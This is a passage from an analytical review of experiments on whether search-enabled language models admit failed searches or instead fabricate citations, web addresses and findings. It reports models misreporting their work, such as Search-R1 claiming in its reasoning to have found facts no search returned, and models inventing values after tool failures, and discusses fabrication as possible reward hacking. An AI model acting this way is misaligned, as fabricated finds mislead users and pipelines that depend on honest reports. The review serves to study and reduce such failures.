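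The other premise is that rewards cause the guessing. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Zain Naboulsi tested this on citations, using 900 questions and twelve versions of openly available models from different stages of training. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and the others had been trained further to be useful assistants. When the prompt asked the further-trained models for at least two citations, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74%. Asking for a long answer without mentioning citations raised it only to 45%, so length explains only part of the rise.

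These results fit the incentive account but do not establish it. Naboulsi predicted that further training would raise fabrication most for obscure but real works, where the incentive to guess is strongest, and found no such pattern. Most of the increase was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, before any training on preferences or rewards. A model that had only learned to follow instructions would also produce more citations when asked for them, including more false ones. The base models rarely cited anything, so their low fabrication rates do not show that they were better at avoiding false citations. Naboulsi answers the question in the paper's title with "possibly, but not proven", because a proof would require changing the reward during training.

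Kalai and colleagues also have a statistical argument about the first stage of training, but it applies less well to citations than to arbitrary facts such as birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) began from the problem of references to nonexistent articles. The later work derives a lower limit on errors for arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The limit should be low for publications, because they usually appear many times, on authors' web pages and in other papers' reference lists. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* acknowledges this and suggests that neural networks may be a poor way to store titles. The limit may be more relevant to a paper like the nitrate study, which few people have cited.

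### What the argument leaves open about models that search

Kalai and colleagues point out that search does not remove the incentive to guess, because the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing convincing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web summary of the research, adds that some questions will remain unanswerable however well a model searches, but that a model can always abstain. Neither point gives a value for f, the rate of false finds when there is nothing to find.

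The proof does not strictly cover an invented reference, because it assumes that every question has some answer, other than abstaining, that would earn the point. If no such paper exists, guessing scores no better than abstaining. The incentive account therefore predicts a false find only if the model cannot detect that the paper is missing, or if a habit of guessing formed on answerable questions carries over. It is plausible that the habit carries over, because tests of searching models can reward it too. In the scoring by Gupta and colleagues, a model that claims a single-answer question has no answer gets zero, the same as for a wrong answer. This is fair because each of those questions has an answer, but for the same reason they cannot be used to measure f.

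The account also does not predict what form a guess will take. A model could make up an address or pick the closest page in its results, and a test that checks only for the right document scores both as zero. The difference matters in a pipeline because checking whether the address loads can catch only the made-up one.

Some false finds are confident errors rather than guesses. A model may be confident that the 2014 study is the paper it was looking for, perhaps because the prompt included a warning that the title might be garbled. Rewarding the model for abstaining when it is unsure would do little to prevent such errors. A searching model can also run another query instead of answering or giving up, and a theory that covers only answering and abstaining does not predict when it will stop searching.

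## Experiments on whether models admit that a search failed

Models have an incentive to guess after a failed search, but the theory does not predict how often they will. To measure this, researchers need searches they know will fail. In October 2026, Chandradevan and colleagues created such searches by deleting the answers from the collection the models searched.

### Deleting the answer

The collection consists of 21 million passages from Wikipedia, which the search tool ranks by keywords. The researchers took 257 questions from Natural Questions, which contains queries that people typed into Google, and 300 from HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from different articles. Each model received every question twice, once with the complete collection and once with a filter that removed the articles that answer the question and any other passage that contained the answer. The tool still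 returned a full list of passages, so the models could not infer the deletion from the list's length. The researchers later scanned all 266,969 passages that the tool returned in the filtered runs, and none contained an accepted answer.

A model could search up to eight times. The standing instructions told it to answer "unknown" if it could not answer the question, so all the models but one (Search-R1, which ran with its own prompt) had permission to abstain from the start. The researchers compared three arrangements:

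- The search tool was unchanged.
- The instructions had one more sentence, which told the model to answer "unknown" rather than guess if the results held no evidence for an answer.
- The tool returned a message about the failure in place of the passages.

In one version, the message explained that the tool had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. Another version added advice to try a different query or answer "unknown". The table shows how often each model abstained when the answer was missing, averaged over the two sets of questions.

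| Model | Unchanged tool | Added sentence | Explanation from the tool | Explanation and advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 6% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | not run | 1% | 5% |

With the unchanged tool, the first three models abstained on 24.4% of the unanswerable questions on average and answered 64.5% wrongly. The added sentence raised abstention to 32.3%. The explanation from the tool raised it to 83.7% and cut wrong answers to 10.5%. Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent of the three. After the explanation, it abstained on 80% of the HotpotQA questions but only 34% of those from Natural Questions.

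About 65% of the wrong answers with the unchanged tool contained words copied from one of the irrelevant passages. This is similar to a model returning the 2014 study of a neighboring county because it was in the search results.

The wording of the message also affected how often the models abstained. For the same three models, average abstention was 92.5% with the explanation and advice, 83.7% with the explanation alone, 79.5% with a bare code word and 79.4% with an empty list. Placing a low-confidence warning above the usual passages had almost no effect, with average abstention at 29.2%. The models apparently used the passages whenever they could see them. Telling Qwen3-8B in advance that the tool might report a failure made hardly any difference.

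### Models that answered from memory

Changing the instructions made Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 abstain more often than changing the tool did. On average, they abstained on 1.4% of the unanswerable questions with the unchanged tool, 3.2% when the tool gave the explanation and 17.3% when the sentence was added to the instructions. When the tool reported a failure, they usually answered from memory, and on 39% of the questions they were right without having seen a passage that contained the answer.

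The added sentence removed more right answers than wrong ones. Averaged over the two models, abstention rose by 16.0 points, while right answers from memory fell by 9.6 points and wrong answers by 5.1. A user who only wants a fact might be worse off. A pipeline that should not rely on remembered addresses would still benefit from the sentence, but these two models did not follow it most of the time.

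The scoring seems to use only the short answer at the end of each reply. A model that mentioned the failed search and then answered from memory would count as not abstaining, so the low abstention rates do not show that Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 concealed the failure.

Search-R1, a small model trained to search, did misreport what it had found. Its training rewarded matching the expected answer and gave no reward for "unknown". Failure messages made it search more, but it almost never abstained. Even when the tool suggested answering "unknown", it did so in only about 5% of cases. In 72% of the episodes that ended in a wrong answer after a failure message, its written reasoning described a finding that no search had returned. For example, after four failure messages in a row, it wrote that it had "found out" that Polonius is the father of Laertes, which is true in *Hamlet* but was not in any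 search result.

### Detecting the failure first

In the main experiment, the failure message appeared whenever the answer was missing and never otherwise, so it could not reduce accuracy on answerable questions. Real search tools have to infer from their results that a search failed, and Chandradevan and colleagues tested several ways to do this.

The simplest detector uses statistics of the search engine's scores, such as the gap between the best result and the rest. The researchers set it to raise a false alarm on at most 5% of answerable questions in a calibration set. With Qwen3-8B, it caught 16% of the unanswerable questions from Natural Questions and 37% of those from HotpotQA. Abstention rose to about 26% on both datasets, compared with 91% and 97% when the same message was used with perfect detection.

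A stricter detector used a language model to read each passage and discard any that could not support an answer. It flagged 61% and 71% of the unanswerable questions, and Qwen3-8B then abstained on 54% and 57%. But it also wrongly flagged 28% and 34% of the answerable questions. With Haiku 4.5, the same detector lowered accuracy on answerable HotpotQA questions from 54.0% to 45.3%. In a fallback search, these errors would mean missing documents that the search had found.

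### What carries over to finding documents

The questions were about facts from Wikipedia, so the models often knew the answers. They would rarely know the web address of a paper like the nitrate study, so an answer from memory would nearly always be wrong. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 might then abstain more often, or they might write a plausible address. The experiment doesn't show which, because the researchers never asked for a web address.

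Finding a known paper also differs from answering a question, because the model can compare the title, authors and year in each result with the citation instead of having to judge whether a passage contains the answer. That should make a failed search easier to recognise, both for the model and for a program that filters the results. A different paper with almost the same title would still be hard to rule out.

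A developer who uses a provider's built-in search may also be unable to add the failure message, because the results go straight to the model. A developer who runs a separate search tool can first compare the results' titles with the requested one and return "no result matches this title" instead of a list of near misses. The experiment suggests that returning this message would help with some models and do little for others, so a developer would have to test it again after changing models.

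### More searching and less abstention

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, with and without search, on 1,188 questions. Some had no answer in any collection because they asked about the future, had a false premise (such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out necessary context. The rest were similar questions that do have answers, chosen to match the unanswerable ones.

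Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the share of correct abstentions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. More than half of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, and one of them improved slightly. Search therefore did modest harm to most of these models, and it did not make them better at recognising a question without an answer.

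The retrieved documents made a much larger difference. Models abstained correctly on only 16% to 20% of the unanswerable questions when all the documents seemed to support an answer, but on 89% to 99% when all of them indicated that the question had no answer. Documents indicating that there was no answer made up only 13% to 22% of the search results for these questions. They would probably be even rarer in a search for a paper, because few web pages mention that a paper has no free copy.

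Most of the models in this test are now old, but newer ones also have trouble abstaining. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks, each with one task the model should carry out and one it should decline. A model succeeded on a pair only if it handled both tasks correctly. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models acted correctly 80.6% of the time and abstained correctly 59.1% of the time.

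### An agent that declined in half of its failures

Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *From Crawled to Published*. They gave OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, with live web search, 100 puzzles from BrowseComp+, each of which identifies a person, place or work through several obscure clues. The prompt told the model to use only what it retrieved, not to ask for clarification, and to "commit to a single, specific final answer".

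The model failed on 63 puzzles. In 33 of these, it reported finding nothing that fitted all the clues, although the prompt required an answer. In the other 30, it named the wrong person or thing, usually one that fitted some of the clues, and cited a source each time.

Every puzzle has an answer, so in the 33 cases where the model reported finding none, it was honest but probably missed something it could have found. In the 30 false finds, it gave a wrong answer. Since the model was right on about 37 puzzles, roughly 45% of the answers it gave were wrong. A program that received those answers would have no sign of which to reject, since the wrong ones had citations too.

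### Why the results disagree

These rates have different denominators. One divides the 33 declines by the number of failures on solvable puzzles, while Chandradevan and colleagues divide abstentions by the total number of questions whose answer they had deleted. The models and prompts also differ.

Memory probably explains part of the remaining difference. When Chen and colleagues asked gpt-5-mini to answer without any documents, it got 67% of a set of HotpotQA questions right but none of the BrowseComp+ puzzles. A model that doesn't remember an answer has less to answer with when the search fails. In this respect, finding an obscure paper is more like BrowseComp+ than HotpotQA.

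Whether a model admits failure also depends on what the search returns. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models five passages with each question and a prompt that allowed them to abstain. In one version, none of the passages contained the answer. In another, Setiawan replaced the right answer in one passage with a wrong one of the same kind, such as a different singer's name. The models answered at most 1% of the questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when a passage supported a wrong answer. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error.

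A near miss in a search for a paper falls between these two cases. The 2014 study looks relevant, but its title and year show that it is the wrong paper. Setiawan's altered passages contained no such clue, so the models could detect the error only from memory or from an oddity in the text. The 41.6% is therefore not an estimate of how often a model would accept the 2014 study, but it suggests that a model that reliably abstains when results are irrelevant may still fail when they look right.

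### Permission to answer "not found"

Permission to abstain has a moderate effect on its own. When Xie and colleagues told six models that abstaining was a valid response, correct abstentions rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, and accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. With examples of good abstentions, correct abstentions reached 63.4% and accuracy was 69.6%. When the model first assessed whether the question could be answered, correct abstentions were 61.5% and accuracy was 69.9%.

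In the earlier invented example, 65% of the finds at the last step were right. If permission had the same relative effect there, it would raise that share to about 69%, which would be a useful gain but would not make the last step reliable.

The answer format let Setiawan's models abstain even without an explicit rule. With the rule added, they answered from a misleading passage on 41.6% of questions, down from 58.2%. But they also answered fewer questions when all the passages supported the right answer, 79.3% instead of 91.7%, and about 46% of the answers lost in this way had been right.

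A test has to count the answers a system misses as well as its false finds. *Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026) compared several ways of searching a long financial report. One system correctly declined all five questions that the report does not answer, but it also declined eight that the report does answer. Five questions are too few to estimate a rate, but the result shows that a system can have a perfect record on unanswerable questions and still decline too readily.

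Some models may also not need permission to decline, since gpt-5-mini declined 33 times without it. None of these experiments measured the effect of permission on a search for a known document, so the `"found": false` option in DeepSciVerify's prompts could work better or worse than these figures suggest.

### A ban on guessing

The sentence added in the study by Chandradevan and colleagues is a ban of this kind. It raised abstention by 8 points in one group of models and 16 in the other, but both groups still answered most of the unanswerable questions.

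A ban on using memory can appear to work perfectly when the model is tested without any documents. Chen and colleagues told gpt-5-mini to answer only from the documents provided and to reply that there was not enough context if the information was missing. When they provided no documents, it gave no right answers to the HotpotQA questions, although it could answer 67% of them from memory. With the same prompt and retrieved passages, it answered at least 8 of 100 questions correctly even though the answer appeared nowhere in the passages. The model evidently followed the ban less strictly once it had some relevant text. A fallback search nearly always returns some relevant text, so the second test is closer to practice.

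Models can also ignore a ban on guessing when the output format requires an answer. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked models how people had reacted to a social media post, but showed them only the number of likes and replies. Forbidding the models to infer a reaction cut fabricated answers in free text from 39% to 4%. When the models had to fill in a form with a required field for the reaction, the ban made no difference to four of the six models. This part of the experiment had only ten trials per model, but the effect was large, with GPT-5.5 fabricating an answer every time, with or without the ban.

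DeepSciVerify bans invented addresses in particular, and none of these experiments tested that.

### A found/not-found field

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) report the strongest result for any of these devices in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash about invented bank accounts, stock levels and similar records that it could look up only by calling a tool. The tool always failed, either by returning an error or by reporting success but delivering an empty, garbled, outdated or redacted value.

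In the main analysis, 14.10% of the answers to 688 questions were dishonest, meaning that the model either gave a value it did not have or invented a reason for withholding it. The model never answered dishonestly under the main prompt when the tool returned an error. When the tool reported success despite a fault, the rate of dishonest answers depended on the fault and reached 45.3% for redacted values.

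The researchers then required the model to begin its answer with a line stating whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED, and listed what counts as a failure. The rate of dishonest answers fell to 0.87%. When they told the model to verify the result but gave it no way to report failure, the rate was 4.51% or 6.54%, depending on the version.

The status line also helped, though less, under prompts from three popular frameworks for building such systems. With the prompt from CrewAI, dishonest answers fell from 28.29% to 6.09%. When the model wrote FAILED, the rest of its answer was honest more than 99% of the time. When it left the line out, it fabricated a value in nearly half of its answers, so a program should treat a missing status line as a warning.

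Every tool call in the test failed, so the results don't measure how often the line would make a model report failure after a successful search. The faulty values were also mostly easy to recognise, such as a string of symbols in place of a bank balance. A fallback search can return a near miss that looks like a success, and a model that mistakes the 2014 study for the right paper would write OK.

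Setiawan's format had a similar field, in which the model chose "answer" or "abstain" for the whole reply. Even without a rule about abstaining, the three models answered only about 6% of the questions on average when no passage contained the answer. In a comparable situation in the study by Chandradevan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B answered most questions. The field may explain the difference, but the models, prompts and number of searches also differed.

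Restricting a model to a fixed list of answers doesn't always help, however. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) tested models that had to pick a tool or answer "None". When the smallest model was tested in Korean, cutting off its answer after the first line lowered abstention accuracy by 20.0 points. Restricting the answer to a fixed list then raised accuracy by 19.5 points, leaving it 0.5 points below where it started.

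### Fields that may be left empty

Usman compared three answer formats: free text, a form whose fields were all required, and a form that let the model leave individual fields empty or mark them "insufficient evidence". The table shows how often models fabricated the reaction to the post. GPT-5.5 and the open models had 40 trials per format, while Opus 4.8 had more for the two forms.

| Model | Free text | Form with optional fields | Form with required fields |
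|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Allowing empty fields stopped GPT-5.5 from making up answers but did little for Sonnet 4.6 and most of the open models. When the fields were required, Haiku 4.5 never made up an answer because it refused to fill in the form and wrote an explanation instead. Opus 4.8 did the same in 39 of 53 trials. A program that expects a completed form would treat these honest answers as errors, so it should treat a response without a valid form as a possible "not found".

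Two of the open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, were also in Setiawan's test, where they nearly always abstained when the answer was missing. In Usman's test they fabricated a reaction even when the software forced them to follow the form and "insufficient evidence" was an allowed value. Having the model abstain once for the whole reply may work better than allowing it to abstain in each field, because it has to decide whether it has an answer before it fills in the details. But the tasks are also very different, since it is easier to guess a crowd's mood from the number of likes than to name a fact that none of the passages mentions.

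A sensible form for a fallback search would have a found/not-found field first and an address field that can be empty. None of these experiments tested that combination on addresses.

### A demand for evidence from the page

A prompt could require the model to copy something that only the right page would show, such as the authors' names, the year or the first sentence of the abstract. None of these experiments compared searches with and without this requirement, though they provide some related evidence.

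In another of Usman's tests, models had to fill in a form about a customer's phone call without a transcript. The form required the customer's mood and a representative quotation. In all 20 trials, GPT-5.5 invented the mood but wrote that no quotation was available. Requiring a quotation did not stop the model from inventing the mood, but it did reveal the missing evidence, so a program that checked the quotation field could have rejected the whole form.

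Other models do invent quotations. In the test with the social media post, several open models typically quoted a reaction that nobody had written. A quotation is therefore useful mainly if a program can check whether it appears on the page.

Asking a model to quote a source is a stronger check than asking it only to cite one. All 30 of gpt-5-mini's wrong answers on BrowseComp+ cited a page, and the page often matched part of the description. Having the model copy the list of authors from the page would show that the 2014 nitrate study is the wrong document if its authors differ from those in the citation the model was given. This check would miss a preprint or a correction notice by the same authors, and a model could copy the names from the citation without opening the page.

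## Experiments on finding a document that is known to exist

A model can copy a passage accurately from the wrong page, and a researcher can be sure this has happened only by knowing in advance which document is right. Several groups have picked papers or news articles they already had, described them to models with web search, and compared the results with the originals. These tests resemble a fallback search, although the documents are often easier to find than the ones that databases miss.

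### Reference details from a title

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 931 papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. They gave the models each paper's title with one or two authors' names, and asked for the paper's BibTeX entry, a reference in a format that many scientists use to build bibliographies. They switched on each provider's search tool, and the models used these tools for 97.4% of the entries.

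The researchers scored nine fields in each entry: the type of publication, author, title, year, journal or conference, volume, issue number, pages and DOI. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field. About 10.1% of the fields were missing, 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% had no identifiable source, and 1.0% came from a different paper.

A program can retrieve a paper without its page numbers, but a wrong DOI may lead it to a different paper. The models gave the right DOI 75.5% of the time, no DOI 16.0% of the time, and a wrong DOI 8.5% of the time. A hand check showed that some of the wrong DOIs belonged to a preprint of the right paper.

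The papers fell into three groups. The famous ones were the most cited papers from 2010 to 2022. The rarely cited ones were in the bottom quarter of their journal or conference by citations, and half had only a few or none. The recent ones appeared in 2025 or 2026, mostly after the period that the models' training covers well.

| | Famous | Rarely cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields right, range over models | 60–68% | 43–50% | 23–39% |
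| DOI right | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |
| Share of fields right | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% |
| – GPT-5 | 91.7% | 81.4% | 56.9% |
| – Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.4% | 77.8% | 54.7% |
| – Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1% | 86.8% | 83.4% |

Rao and Callison-Burch take the drop as a sign that the models rely heavily on parametric memory even when they can search. That is plausible, but famous papers also have more web pages that list their details, so search alone would also do better on them. The providers' interfaces do not show whether a model copied a field from a page or recalled it.

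Memory cannot explain the whole drop. GPT-5's training data is reliable up to October 2024, so the model should not have remembered artificial intelligence papers from either 2025 or 2026. Yet it got 59.7% of the fields right for the 2025 papers and only 34.6% for the 2026 papers. The more likely reason is that search engines had not yet indexed many of the newest papers.

### One wrong field or the wrong paper

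Half of the entries had an error, but an entry with an error could still identify the right paper. For example, Gemini 3 Flash identified a well-known conference paper correctly but gave its pages as 539–547 instead of 548–556, which would not affect a program looking for the text.

In a much worse case, Rao and Callison-Burch asked for "Impact of relapse site on oncological outcomes after radical nephroureterectomy", a 2016 item on a kidney operation. GPT-5 returned "Clinical implications of intravesical recurrence after radical nephroureterectomy", a real paper from the same year with the same first author. The entry was coherent because its journal, volume and DOI all belonged to that other paper. DeepSciVerify's title formula would give this pair 0.29 if it drops "after" as a common word and 0.38 if it doesn't, which are on either side of the 0.30 threshold.

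Of the 2,793 entries, 1,372 had at least one error. Of these, 895 had only one or two wrong fields, and 463 had three or more but no clear sign of a different paper. Rao and Callison-Burch classified the remaining 14, or 0.5% of all entries, as entirely the wrong paper, which they defined as having at least three fields taken from elsewhere.

That count is probably too low. In the kidney example, the volume, issue and pages fit the other paper's journal, but the scoring marked them as invented. That left three fields as evidence of a wrong paper, which is the minimum. If one more had been marked as invented, the entry would have gone into the mixed group.

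The data also suggest that at most about 7% of entries have the wrong paper. A wrong paper should leave at least one field marked as coming from elsewhere, and only about 230 fields carried that mark. The 14 known cases account for at least 42 of them. Even if each remaining field came from a separate wrong paper, the total would be about 200 entries.

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend comparing the author, year and journal, because a wrong paper usually differs from the right one in several of these. In the kidney example, only the journal would have revealed the error. However, requiring the journal to match exactly would also reject a preprint of the right paper.

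### Papers like those in a fallback search

Results for the rarely cited papers are a better indication of how a fallback search would perform than results for the famous ones, which the databases would nearly always find first. Medical and rarely cited papers account for 11 of the 14 clear cases in which the search returned the wrong paper. The recent papers are hard to find partly because search engines have not yet indexed them, which does not explain why a 2011 study in a regional journal is hard to find.

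Even the rarely cited papers were easier to find than the nitrate paper would be. Rao and Callison-Burch took all 931 papers from OpenAlex, one of the databases that DeepSciVerify queries for abstracts, and chose only papers from 40 prominent journals and conferences. They also gave the models each paper's exact title, whereas some papers reach the last step because the citation garbles the title.

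*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* indicates that poor descriptions make papers harder to find. Its experiment used 104 computer science papers and descriptions such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". Some descriptions gave the authors' full names and the year, while others only hinted at the topic. Claude Sonnet 4.5, using web search alone, found the right paper 51.3% of the time, though often with faulty details. It returned a different paper 18.6% of the time and none 30.1% of the time, so about 27% of the papers it returned were wrong.

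When the same model could search DBLP, a computer science bibliography that held all 104 papers, the rate at which it found nothing fell to between 1% and 2%. The rate at which it returned the wrong paper hardly declined, to between 15% and 16%. A better index helps the model find more papers, but it doesn't help it decide which of two papers a vague description refers to. A fallback search should therefore use the whole citation, not just the title, which is all DeepSciVerify uses to search for full texts.

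### Several titles in one request

A developer with many missing papers might save money by putting several titles in one request. In *PaperAsk*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such requests on computer science papers from arXiv. They used the exact titles and first confirmed that an ordinary search engine, restricted to arXiv, returned the right paper as the top result. They then asked ChatGPT and Gemini, through their public websites, for three, five or ten BibTeX entries per request.

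A request failed if any entry had wrong details, was missing or did not belong. This scoring makes long requests look worse than short ones even if the model handles each title equally well. If each title fails with probability q, independently of the others, a request with n titles fails with probability

1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>.

The table shows the reported failure rates, with the value of q that each one implies in brackets.

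| Model | 3 titles | 5 titles | 10 titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% (0.7%) | 18% (3.9%) | 98% (32%) |
| GPT-5 | 9% (3.1%) | 26% (5.8%) | 78% (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% (1.0%) | 13% (2.7%) | 48% (6.3%) |

Gemini failed 48% of the ten-title requests, but the scoring inflates this figure because one wrong title fails the whole request. A 48% failure rate implies an error in about 6% of the titles. If the error rate had stayed at 1% per title, about 10% of the requests would have failed, so Gemini also did worse on each title as the list grew.

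The assumption of independence does not hold for GPT-5, which often left out several entries at once. With ten titles, it refused or returned an incomplete list in 66% of cases. Gemini always returned as many entries as requested, but 35% of its ten-title answers contained an arXiv number that belonged to a different paper. A program can detect and retry GPT-5's failures, which were mostly missed finds, but Gemini's failures were false finds with working addresses, so they would pass a liveness check.

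Wu and colleagues checked the sources and found that the models had searched well beyond arXiv, including in code repositories, and had picked up conflicting details. GPT-5 had refused to list some papers in groups, but it listed them without problems when the researchers asked for one at a time. The researchers give no failure rate for single titles, but the trend is a good reason to send one title per request, as DeepSciVerify does.

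Models failed in a different way on requests about a single paper. Wu and colleagues gave them a paper's title and address and asked for the last sentence of its introduction, its figure and table captions, and the number of each. GPT-5 failed 73% of the time and Gemini 91%, with one wrong item again counting as a failure. The models often took the sentence from the abstract, and some captions came from other pages about the paper, such as a blog post that paraphrased it. This is another reason to check a model's quotations against the downloaded file.

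These results come from public websites in 2025, but a pipeline would normally use a developer interface. Wu and colleagues repeated the extraction task through such an interface, with up to ten tool calls per request. GPT-5 got 88% to 92% of the cases right, depending on its settings, while the older GPT-4o got 39% to 51%. Much of the earlier failure seems to come from the public service's shallow reading, which a developer can change.

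### Articles the tools could not open

A model may identify an article and still be unable to reach it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. The reviewers had collected 102 articles containing that exact phrase. Five AI tools received the same instructions to find as many such articles as possible and give evidence that the phrase appears in each. The tools had no list of titles, so this is harder than known-item retrieval, but the researchers knew all the correct answers.

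Two of the tools, Codex and Claude Code, are coding agents, which run on the user's computer and can operate a browser. The researchers ran both again after signing in to a university library.

| Tool | Articles found | Found after library login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | not run |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 | not run |
| Claude Code | 15 | 79 |
| Claude's web interface | 7 | not run |

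The five initial searches together found 57 articles and missed 45. Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so it may have found more than 16. The tools found 78% of the articles from 2020 onward but 48% of those from 1995 to 2019.

Most of the gain after login came from journals on the platform of one publisher, Wiley. The agents also faced barriers other than paywalls. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, and Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles. Codex got in and found 8. Some older articles in the journal *Weather* exist online only as scanned images, so no search could match the phrase inside them. Logging in gave the agents access to subscription journals and also got them past some of the blocks, and Al Kalbani and colleagues cannot separate the two effects.

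*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with the gain from library access. Chatbots named 328 of 442 studies (74.2%) from 20 medical reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews, and whether a study was free to access made no significant difference. A study counted as found if any chatbot named it in any run, so the figure is weak evidence of what a single search would find. The results probably differ because a chatbot can name a study from its abstract or another paper's reference list, but has to reach the full text to find a phrase in the body. A fallback search for full texts also has to reach the text.

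Al Kalbani and colleagues found no invented articles in the five scored searches. The tools named 120 results that matched the benchmark, counting repeats, although two reports gave real articles the wrong titles. If the 120 results were independent, finding no invented articles would still be consistent with an invention rate of up to about 2.5%. Requiring the tools to show the phrase in each article may have helped, but the researchers did not run the search without this requirement. A sixth search, with Google's NotebookLM, listed a nonexistent article under the DOI of an unrelated paper. The researchers had excluded that search because it drew on the benchmark's own public data.

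### News articles in 2025 and 2026

The best-known test of this kind, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, March 2025), is now mostly of historical interest. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, for 1,600 queries in total. The tools had to name the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article among the first three results.

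In CJR's test, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT named the wrong article 134 times out of 200, expressed doubt 15 times and never declined to answer. Only Microsoft's Copilot declined more often than it answered. Some publishers blocked the tools' crawlers, so the tools could understandably fail to find those articles, but CJR expected them to report that they had failed.

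Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 had links that led to error pages, and it often invented an address even when it had identified the article correctly. A program following such a link would not reach the article, though a person could search for the headline.

Each tool received each excerpt only once, and its answers could differ on another day. They can vary partly because a tool may search the web on one occasion and not on another. In a later article, CJR attributes ChatGPT's conflicting answers about a recent event to this inconsistency.

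Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, ran a much larger test from February 9 to 22, 2026. Each day they wrote questions about that day's BBC reports in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, and put them to six chatbots with search turned on. They asked 2,100 questions in all, each with five possible answers. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. The older GPT-4o mini got 69.0%.

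The large apparent improvement is between two tests that measure different things. The Tow Center asked for a particular article, while Suzgun and colleagues asked for a fact and accepted it from any source. Their test also gave the chatbots answer options, and when the researchers removed these for one day's questions, average accuracy fell from about 87% to about 70%. With the options but without search, the chatbots got 51% to 61% of the North American questions right.

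These scores are a poor measure of whether a model found the original article. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, Grok 4 linked to the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, the two Gemini models in 6.9% and 4.1%, and the other three in 0.2% or less. GPT-5, one of those three, was right 85% of the time but hardly ever cited the BBC, whose articles the questions came from. The BBC restricts AI crawlers, so the low rates reflect legal choices as well as search quality. An audit by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) found something similar in Canada. When models with search switched on were asked about 140 particular news articles, 52% of their answers linked to at least one Canadian news site.

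Most of the chatbots' errors came from the search. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models classify the 1,497 errors. In 38.8% of the errors, the chatbot had found nothing sufficiently relevant, and in 32.7% it had used a source on the same topic with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article gave the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but one chatbot found an English page that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other languages. When answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

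The best chatbots in 2026 could find enough recent news to answer most questions, which earlier systems often could not. The typical error had become harder to notice because a real page on the right subject supported it. Suzgun and colleagues did not test whether the links opened, so their results don't show whether invented web addresses had become rarer since 2025.

### Why a perfect score would not be enough

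Because every document in these tests exists, the tests can measure how often a model misses a document or returns another in its place, the rates needed to estimate s and w in the earlier formula. They can also detect invented details of a real document, such as Grok 3's addresses. But they cannot measure f, the rate at which a model returns something when there is nothing to find.

Suppose a model had a perfect record in all of these experiments, so that s = 1 and w = 0. Suppose also, as in the earlier invented example, that 40% of the requests that reach the last step are for findable papers. About 93% of the model's finds would be right if f is 0.05, but only 69% if f is 0.30, even though its record would be the same in both cases.

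Rao and Callison-Burch give a missing field no more credit than a wrong one, so a model can also raise its score by guessing, as in the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined.

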